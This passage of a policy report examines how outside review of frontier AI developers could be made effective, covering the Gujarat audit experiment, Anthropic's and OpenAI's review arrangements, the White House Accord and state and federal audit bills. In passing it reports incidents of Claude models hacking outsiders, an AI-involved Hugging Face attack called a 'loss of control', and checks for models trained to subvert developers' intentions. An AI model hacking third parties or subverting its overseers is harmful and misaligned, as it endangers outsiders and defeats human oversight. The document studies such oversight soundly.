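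The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which often still exceeded the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board's penalties, which were harshest for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, the board had cut off electricity or water to about one plant in ten. Honest reports reduced pollution because they went to a board that could penalize the plants.

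The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. If a common fund pays but the plant still chooses, auditors can still win work by being lenient. An assigned auditor on a very low fee can't afford to take measurements, and an auditor whose work nobody re-checks can take a bribe on top of the higher fee. Pay for accuracy was added a year later, and reported pollution under the new system jumped at that point. This suggests that paying for accuracy had its own effect, though something else could have changed at the same time.

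### Would the remedies proposed for AI have worked there?

Koivula and Tlaie's plan is the closest to the Gujarat system. AI companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent non-profit would run it, choose the assessors and pay them. Each company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. A $50 million contribution would be more than three times what METR received in 2024.

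The plan would pass the Gujarat test only if companies had to accept the assessors they were given. METR is funded by donors, which is equivalent to pooled pay, but it still depends on companies to invite it. A company that dislikes a voluntary fund's choices can also stop contributing, which a levy set by law would prevent.

The United States uses a levy for a different purpose, to fund the body that oversees auditors. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The Act requires listed companies to fund the board through an annual fee, set roughly in proportion to their market value. The stock market regulator approves the board's budget. A company can't reduce its fee by threatening to go elsewhere, and it pays the same whether the board clears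 or fines its auditor.

But this levy pays only for the overseer, and each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Three former chairmen of the stock market regulator told Congress that companies should have to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. The American reform is therefore closer to Gujarat's re-checks than to its common fund. Brundage and colleagues want a similar overseer for AI, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a reviewer's accreditation.

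Re-checks would suit some AI reviews well. A second team could rerun a random fifth of Corvid's exercises, or re-examine the records behind a compliance review, and compare results. Re-checks would be harder to apply to an adequacy review, because if two careful people disagree about whether severe harm requires stealth, the fund has no measurement it can use to decide which of them to pay more.

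One way round this may be to test the reviewers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. An overseer could plant a few known errors in a safety case, such as an open hazard marked as closed, and count how many each reviewer finds. This wouldn't measure everything that makes a good reviewer, but it would have caught the Nimrod's adviser, who hadn't read the documents.

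Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. In AI, Apollo specialises in deception and SecureBio in biology, so a lottery could easily assign SecureBio to a review of deception. An outside body could instead choose the reviewer for its expertise, which would keep the important feature of the Gujarat system, that the client doesn't choose.

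The evidence from Gujarat gives less support to rotating assessors. Koivula and Tlaie recommend replacing them after a set period, but Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were inventing readings. A plant that loses one lenient auditor can hire another. Rotation might work better if someone other than the client chose the replacement.

Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods, during which people who leave a developer can't review it and people who leave a reviewer can't join a developer they assessed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on cooling-off periods. A ban on holding shares would stop reviewers from profiting when a developer they clear does well. Koivula and Tlaie think this risk is real in AI because many qualified people come from AI developers and can't sell their shares for some time.

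The experiment tested neither rule. Both are reasonable, but they address the reviewer's personal finances, while the problem in Gujarat came from the audit firm's need for customers. A firm whose staff own no shares and never change jobs still has that need. The rules also exclude some of the people who know most about how a developer works, which is a serious drawback in a field of a few hundred people.

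A publicly funded reviewer has no client, but public funding doesn't guarantee good inspections. The High Court introduced private audits in Gujarat because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing, and the pollution board had about 20,000 plants to monitor. Britain's AISI is better placed because it has a large budget and only a few frontier developers to examine. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had substantially fewer resources in January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. A government reviewer may also face pressure from ministers who want their country's AI companies to do well.

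### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Fathom, a policy non-profit, wants a market in reviews. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which government would decide what safety outcomes it wants and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check whether AI systems achieve them. Developers that opted in would get a mark of trust and a clearer legal position. Several bills and statutes now use versions of this idea. Fathom helped draft one of the bills. It says that its money comes from philanthropists and that it takes no corporate donations.

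Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that companies can't be left to check themselves. In August, he and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who helped develop the idea of competing private regulators, pointed out that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them (Freedman and Hadfield 2026). He has also argued that licensed verifiers could keep the technical facts separate from political choices.

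Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that developers will shop for the most lenient verifier, as banks did with the rating agencies, which also had government approval. He thinks leniency was in the agencies' interest, because strictness would have lost them customers at once, while the penalties for leniency came years later and never threatened their survival. Andersen did lose its clients after Enron, but Scholl notes that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain.

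Customers might not correct the problem either. Miles Brundage told Fortune (2026) that independent laboratories test the batteries in a vacuum cleaner so that it won't catch fire. The buyer wants a strict test because the fire would be in the buyer's house. Scholl argues that some AI buyers may prefer a lightly checked product with more features, since much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on other people.

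Freedman accepts that the incentive exists. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big labs for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". His answer is the licence, which the government can revoke if a verifier fails to deliver the required outcomes. So the two men disagree mainly about whether a government would catch a lenient verifier in time.

The Gujarat auditors also had licences they could lose, and they still reported nearly three readings in ten falsely. Freedman could fairly object that the pollution board hardly read the audits because it had already concluded they were useless. A government that inspected its verifiers properly might get better results. The experiment offers some tentative support for this. At plants that still chose and paid their own auditors, audit firms that had recently been re-checked reported more accurately,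 apparently because they realised they might be checked again.

Because the risks are catastrophic, that kind of inspection has to examine the verifier's work itself, and soon, rather than wait for outcomes. A verifier could approve Corvid's models for ten years without a disaster, and nobody would know whether it had been careful or lucky.

Scholl also sees a dilemma in any attempt to repair the market. Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around, but he says it would also destroy the competition meant to make verifiers improve their methods. In Gujarat, the assigned auditors still competed, but for higher pay rather than the plants' approval. The more accurate half earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter. Verifiers could likewise compete for fees or a larger share of assignments if someone can measure their accuracy. How to do that is still mostly an unsolved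 problem for safety arguments, though not for smoke.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* shares Scholl's objection and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that judged Corvid too generously would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to hire a strict reviewer. This should work best for losses that an insurer can pay and has seen often enough to price. Koivula and Tlaie doubt that AI's largest risks are of that kind, because those risks could be systemic and global. An insurer with $5 billion loses the same $5 billion whether the damage is $50 billion or $5 trillion, so it has no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds what it can pay.

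## What force does a finding have when review is voluntary?

Where no law or insurer requires a review, a developer sets its own rules about when to have one and what to do with the result. Suppose a reviewer concluded that Anthropic's latest risk report was wrong and that its newest model was too dangerous to use. Under version 3.4 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic would have to let a formally appointed reviewer publish that opinion, apart from confidential details, but it wouldn't have to reply.

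### When Anthropic must have a review

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It says it will work toward comprehensive, public review of these reports by outsiders. For now, it has to obtain a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't judge the conclusions from the public version.

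Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it crosses the company's threshold for automated research. This happens if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and that AI accounted for most of the change, which comes close to meeting the doubling test. The estimate was uncertain, and the policy measures progress against a different baseline, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic decides that itself, so even if METR had been certain of the doubling, a review would have been required only if Anthropic agreed.

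A compulsory review also comes late. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of the policy, first approve the risk report and decide on any plans that depend on it. They then send it to the board and the Trust, and the reviewer receives it within a week. Anthropic asks for the reviewer's public comments within 30 days. If the two executives approved a report on 1 March and the board received it on 2 March, the comments could arrive on 8 April, more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later. It also usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback on a draft, and the executives see this feedback if it arrives in time.

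### After an adverse finding

Under Anthropic's policy, the reviewer has to assess the report's reasoning, state any disagreements and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The reviewer's findings are published, but Anthropic hasn't promised to accept the recommendations or to explain publicly why it rejects them. The company has to publish its reasons for thinking that a model's benefits justify its risks, but it can do that without mentioning the reviewer.

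The two executives normally make the final decision. The board and the Trust must also approve it if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create.

Anthropic has promised to delay development or release in some circumstances. If it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor was close, it would wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. It would also wait if every competitor with such a model had strong safety measures that Anthropic hadn't yet matched. A reviewer might show that Anthropic's argument was weak, but Anthropic itself judges both the argument's strength and the size of its lead.

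Anthropic recommends something much stricter for the industry as a whole, with third parties overseeing all the relevant frontier developers and determining which of their safety arguments are adequate. It says it can't commit to its industry-wide recommendations alone, because if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That is a serious argument against promising to pause alone, but it hardly applies to promising to answer a reviewer, because a reply would take a few pages of writing and wouldn't put Anthropic behind its competitors.

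About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. It limits this compliance review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The company could ignore every recommendation from an outside reviewer and still pass, because the policy doesn't forbid it.

### How easily the rules change

Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

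Some of these changes helped outside reviewers. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic committed to disclosing when it redacts a public risk report. But the July version guaranteed the unredacted report to only 200 employees, whereas the previous version had promised it to all staff with regular clearance.

The July version also revised the automated research threshold, which is one of the triggers for compulsory review. Anthropic clarified that AI tools could make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them and still not cross the threshold, as long as the overall pace was constant or slowing. Reasonable arguments support this change, since the company wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, but it means that the company under review can redefine the condition that makes a review compulsory.

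The biggest change came in February, when version 3 of the policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a developer stops for safety while less careful ones carry on, hadn't yet arisen. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the rewrite, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, including its key commitments. It accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the common impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

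In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI takes a mixed view of the rewrite. It thinks it's better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and it notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to say about itself.

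### Who reviews OpenAI's safety cases?

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would require developers to document a model's safety before continuing to train it. A serious objection could then stop a dangerous model from being finished, whereas METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports came after the models were on sale.

OpenAI's own staff write the dissent report. A veto creates a hold point for a run, but only OpenAI's senior leaders can issue one.

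The outside assessors work alongside this process, and OpenAI describes their assessments as "complementing our safety cases" in the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz. METR will examine records from a large training run, so at least part of the run must happen first. If Apollo found that training had given models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that would be a strong defeater for a safety case that assumed otherwise, but OpenAI's leaders would still decide whether the next run went ahead.

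At Google DeepMind, the team that reviewed the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro never learned which decision the case was meant to support. Outsiders who don't know what a company was deciding can't tell whether an adverse finding changed the decision.

### The pledges of September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI promised more that September than their written rules required. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies give embedded evaluators employee-like access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for anyone else. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

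On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of controls:

- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- The company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
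- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

Because of the words "as intended", the clause requires only something close to a compliance review. Suppose Corvid, the invented developer, designs a filter to block 60% of requests for help with hacking, and it blocks 60%. An auditor could accurately report that the filter is operating as intended without asking what happens to the other 40%. An auditor could also judge whether the controls are adequate, but a company can keep its promise without allowing that.

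The committee must have problems fixed, which is more than Anthropic's policy requires after an outside review. But the committee belongs to the company, and the Accord has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

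By December, the companies had delivered the following:

| Pledge | What it promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September | Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | Six METR researchers have such access, with some exceptions; other evaluators are at an earlier stage |
| OpenAI, 12 September | To match Anthropic | Agreements with four organisations, each for specific assessments |
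| White House Accord, 29 September | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company, and oversight by a board committee | Anthropic and OpenAI both linked their evaluator programmes to the Accord |

Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator, METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the METR arrangement as following from both the September pledge and the Accord, and says the company is in early discussions with several other organisations. However, Anthropic's first embedded partner was Accenture. NPR points out that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, a possible conflict of interest that neither company's press release mentioned.

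OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project at the company's offices, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well have met its commitments under the Accord. But he notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the Accord and left out Altman's stronger pledge, so it looks as if the company is retreating to the easier promise. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still prove him wrong.

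Neither pledge guarantees every reviewer enough time. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and received four. A voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take a legal mandate.

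### Publicity and staff pressure

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may still face other consequences, the most visible of which is bad publicity. Altman made his pledge after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public and Anthropic had promised an evaluator programme of its own. When the November terms fell short, researchers compared them with his promise, and OpenAI defended the terms in a statement to NPR. Publicity had helped to produce the promise and then a public explanation, but it had not yet produced the promised access.

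Publicity can also make a company defend decisions that no rule requires it to defend. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin's complaints included the weaker commitments in version 3 of the policy and a letter, later walked back, in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of misconfigured tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Amodei replied at length, citing costly decisions such as delaying Mythos. A comply-or-explain duty would require a similar reply every time, even when the critic had a smaller audience.

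Staff can exert pressure because developers compete to hire them. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account and it flatters Anthropic, but the mechanism is plausible in a field where a few hundred people have the skills a company needs.

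Current employees have more information but also more to lose. Anthropic promises at least 200 of them the full risk report, so they could recognise when the company was playing down a reviewer's finding. It also lets them report breaches of the policy anonymously and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. But after the dismissals at OpenAI, whatever the reasons for them, three researchers who had urged the company to work with outsiders no longer have any say inside it.

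Boards could put more pressure on executives, since they can overrule or replace them. At Anthropic, the most direct way to apply that pressure is the Trust's right to request a review. The Trust had held this right for more than three months when the August 2026 risk report came out, but had not used it.

### Contracts and the courts

A contract with a customer or insurer can make a voluntary review obligatory. Suppose a bank agrees to buy Corvid's model on condition that Corvid keeps an independent safety review up to date and reports any serious finding within ten days. If a reviewer then discovers that untrained people can use the model to break into networks, Corvid has to tell the bank, which can cancel the contract. An insurer could impose a similar condition and refuse to pay if Corvid had concealed the finding. In both cases the finding can cost Corvid money, even though Corvid promised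 the reviewer nothing. This would work best when the buyer bears the risk, as the bank does here. A customer who only wants a cheap writing assistant has little reason to negotiate over catastrophic risks.

A state can also sue a developer over its conduct while outside review remains voluntary. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. His quoted complaints concern incidents and the company's culture, so the case isn't clear evidence that a court would enforce a safety pledge. Outside reviewers' findings could become evidence in such a case, particularly if the company had ignored a warning.

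American consumer law generally forbids companies from deceiving customers about their products. If Corvid advertised that independent experts reviewed every model before launch, and then launched one without review, a regulator could treat the advertisement as deceptive even without a law about AI. The regulator would have much more trouble showing deception if Corvid had said only that it "aims to work toward" outside review.

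Investors have similar protection. Securities law can make a company liable for materially misleading statements in the documents it uses to sell shares, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has filed such a document with the American stock market regulator. If a developer told investors that outsiders had confirmed its safety work when the reviewer had found the evidence inadequate, the review could help shareholders prove that they had been misled. But the law would penalise the misleading statement, not the model's release, so a company could avoid that liability by describing the bad review accurately and still release the model.

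Legal liability for broken promises also gives companies a reason to word them loosely. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap, a public plan for improving its safeguards, as "not hard commitments". That description is honest, and it makes a lawsuit over a missed goal harder to win. A court could more easily judge whether Anthropic had broken a firm promise, such as completing an outside review whenever a highly capable model's risk report is heavily redacted, though Anthropic can amend that promise before it applies.

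## What do the laws and bills require?

At the end of 2026, Illinois was the only American state that required frontier developers to have an outside audit, and it gave them until 2028 to start. California had passed laws about who may verify AI systems, and New York had passed a safety law that did not require audits. Congress had several bills before it but had passed none. In the European Union, officials can restrict a model after outside experts warn them about it, but the code that governs outside reviews is voluntary.

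The useful questions about each law or bill are who does the review, whether they check compliance or adequacy, when they do it, who sees the result, and what happens if the result is bad. Usually, an official may respond to a bad result but doesn't have to, and the finding is only a report until one does.

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, in early July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

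The developer hires the auditor. The clause calls for "an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026), and the auditor measures compliance against the developer's own published safety framework. At Corvid, the invented developer, the auditor would check whether the company kept to its 10% limit on hard hacking exercises, but not whether that limit is safe.

Corvid can't leave out whole subjects, because LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what a framework must address, including catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, third-party evaluations and the risks from models that the company uses internally. But a company can address a subject badly, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. If Corvid's next model was going to solve 15% of the exercises, Corvid could raise the limit to 20%, publish a short justification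 and pass its next audit, though outsiders would at least see that it had raised the limit.

According to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, a technology distributor, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted report within 30 days. Both also go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

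The law requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so an auditor who finds a serious deviation has probably found a breach of the law. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit therefore has legal force only if the attorney general decides to act. If the auditor thinks the framework itself is too weak, the audit duty gives the attorney general no case.

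A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company the audit duty covers, and about what a moderately thorough audit might cost. Bad publicity might worry a developer more. The audit also does not delay a model's release. Before deploying a new model, a developer must publish a report on its risk assessments and how much third-party evaluators were involved, but a developer that used no evaluators could simply say so.

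### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills about outside review, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. They are chapters 179 and 178 of that year's statutes (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026; CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

SB 813 creates a state scheme for independent verification organisations, the kind of verifier that Fathom promotes. The state's Government Operations Agency must certify these organisations by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the site of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

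Developers don't have to use either scheme. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework, in effect from 1 January. So California will decide who qualifies as a verifier, but developers can choose not to hire one. If Corvid never hires a verifier, there will be no adverse finding for anyone to act on.

It's less clear what these verifiers will test. CIO Dive describes their job as assessing compliance with state law. McNerney's office describes a broader scheme, with working groups that help identify safety standards. If the state adopts demanding standards, a check against them could come close to an adequacy review, because the developer wouldn't have written the standards.

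The agency also has to decide how independent a verifier must be. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Under a strict rule against financial ties, those credits might count as money. That could rule out some of the most experienced evaluators, or force them to find another way to pay for such expensive work.

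New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An early draft required a yearly outside audit, but legislators dropped this requirement before passing the bill in 2025. Legislators also removed a plan for audits starting in 2030 from SB 53, California's main frontier safety law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a core template shared by the three states' laws, to which Illinois added its audit requirement.

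A bill in both houses of the New York State Legislature would add third-party verification to the same part of state law. It defines a verifier as someone the developer engages to check compliance with the developer's own framework, so New York would adopt the Illinois test. The legislature has referred the bill to committees.

### Two reviews in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed American text. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It would require compliance reviews and adequacy reviews, done by different reviewers.

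The duties depend on the developer's size. A *large* frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over the past 36 months, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A *very large* one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. All large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. Very large ones would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures are good enough.

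The compliance audit is much like the one in Illinois, with more detail about money and access. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to the systems, staff and unredacted records that the job reasonably requires, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so Corvid would have less freedom to write an easy one.

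Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, describe the kind of material it removed and justify removing it. It would also have to send the unredacted report to the Under Secretary. The Attorney General would receive only the redacted copy.

Breaking the framework would violate the Act. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in to receiving incident reports, could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day and ask a court to order compliance. An auditor's finding that Corvid had ignored its 10% limit could therefore lead to a court order, but Corvid would not have to follow the auditor's advice on how to improve its procedures.

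### Licensed judges of adequacy

The Under Secretary would license the independent verification organisations that carry out adequacy reviews. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. Expert panels could advise on licences.

A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This gives a verifier a strong reason to put its doubts in writing. It might also encourage a nervous verifier to recommend every precaution it can think of, making the important recommendations easier to ignore.

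The licence matters more because the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Like Freedman's plan for a market of verifiers, the bill would rely on the government's power to revoke licences.

Under the bill, a developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier thinks that Corvid's newest model has a 1% chance per year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the model could pass if its expected benefits were worth $5 billion a year.

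That test is much looser than Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million per year. If Corvid's disaster killed 1,000 people, the model would exceed that limit by a factor of 100,000. The test also doesn't account for who gains and who loses, since Corvid's customers could receive most of the benefits while strangers suffered most of the harm. The Under Secretary has to set minimum requirements for assessments and could use them to make the test stricter, but only as far as the bill's definition allows.

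Verifiers would have some rights that Apollo doesn't have under its contract with OpenAI. They could ask for unredacted material and for access to staff whenever they reasonably needed it, and they would have to report any material limit on their access. Their work would also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases.

The bill would require an assessment report at least every six months, but not a separate review before each release. Corvid could receive a report in June, launch a new model in July and wait until December for the next one. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident or a major change to a model. If a verifier learned something new that meant an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this.

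### After a bad assessment

Suppose Corvid is now very large, and its verifier concludes that the newest model's filters are inadequate. On 1 June the verifier sends its report to Corvid and the Under Secretary at the same time. This improves on most reviews so far, in which the company saw a draft and negotiated changes before anyone else read it.

Corvid has until 15 June to tell the verifier in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended fixes. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether Corvid's plans are adequate. By 1 July, Corvid must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

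If Corvid misses these deadlines or leaves out something important, it faces penalties of up to $1 million a day. But the penalty section doesn't list refusing to carry out a recommended fix as a violation. Corvid could apparently satisfy the wording by replying on time that it plans to do nothing. It could keep selling the model even after the Under Secretary read the verifier's opinion that this response was inadequate.

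Another clause might turn some recommendations into orders. It requires the Under Secretary's licensing rules to cover the circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license". The bill doesn't define those circumstances or set a penalty for breaking such a rule, and Corvid's lawyers would certainly point this out. The clause's effect would depend on how a future Under Secretary writes the rules.

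The public would also see less than the government. The bill requires Corvid to publish the verifier's original report but not the later opinion on Corvid's response. It also doesn't require publication of the urgent reports that withdraw an earlier favourable finding. The bill exempts these documents from freedom of information requests, so people couldn't get them from the government. The bill falls short of a comply-or-explain duty because Corvid would answer only to the verifier and the Under Secretary.

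The bill handles redactions better than the existing contracts, under which METR can only complain in public. If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought that Corvid had removed too much, the Under Secretary could read the full report and would have 30 days to decide whether the redactions were allowed.

### Emergency orders

A finding would have more force if the verifier concluded that the danger was imminent, which the bill defines as "present or impending". The verifier would then have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, sale or internal use.

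The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement, that would take effect as soon as the company received it. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. If the company asked for a hearing within ten days, the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

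A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, and the order would normally stay in force during the challenge. Defying an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

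This is the closest any American law or bill comes to letting an outside finding stop a frontier model. Still, the verifier could only ask the Secretary to act. The Secretary would have no deadline for answering a referral and no duty to explain a decision to do nothing, though the verifier would have had to act within three days. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, whose office would have the AI expertise, but the Under Secretary couldn't block or issue an order.

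The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised bans, but if the Secretary ignored a verifier's warning, no other federal official could order a halt on that ground.

The harder cases would probably involve danger that is serious but not imminent. Suppose the verifier thinks a capable attacker will get past Corvid's filters sometime in the next two years, once better tools for evading them exist. That may well be an unacceptable risk under the bill's test, but Corvid could argue that it isn't yet impending. Most of the doubts in the published reviews of safety cases have been of this kind. For example, a licensed verifier that shared METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence on automated research would have obtained a written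 answer from the company, and perhaps better evidence, but no emergency order.

### Will the FRONTIER Act pass?

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By then Democrats had won both houses in the midterm elections, and Trahan was rewriting the bill.

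One argument is over a provision in the bill, as introduced, that would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that put new obligations on developers in certain areas, including third-party audits. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the target. Congress could therefore replace the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

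Trahan released a revised outline on 19 November under which federal law would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that the new version would require audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan hadn't published the full text. Illinois has already prepared for a federal law. The state can accept compliance with federal audit rules that are at least equivalent to its own, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

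Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the time new members take their seats in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), frontier safety rules have support in both parties, but divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. President Trump could also veto a bill. He has resisted anything he thinks could hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

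Even if the bill passed quickly, the first adequacy report might not arrive until July 2029. If the original text became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. Suppose the Under Secretary then licensed the first verifier on 1 January 2028. The very large developers would have another year to hire a verifier, which would then have up to six months to write its report. The compliance audits would begin earlier, in 2028.

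### Other federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. They split the draft into separate bills rather than introducing it as one. The House Science Committee approved 11 of them in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

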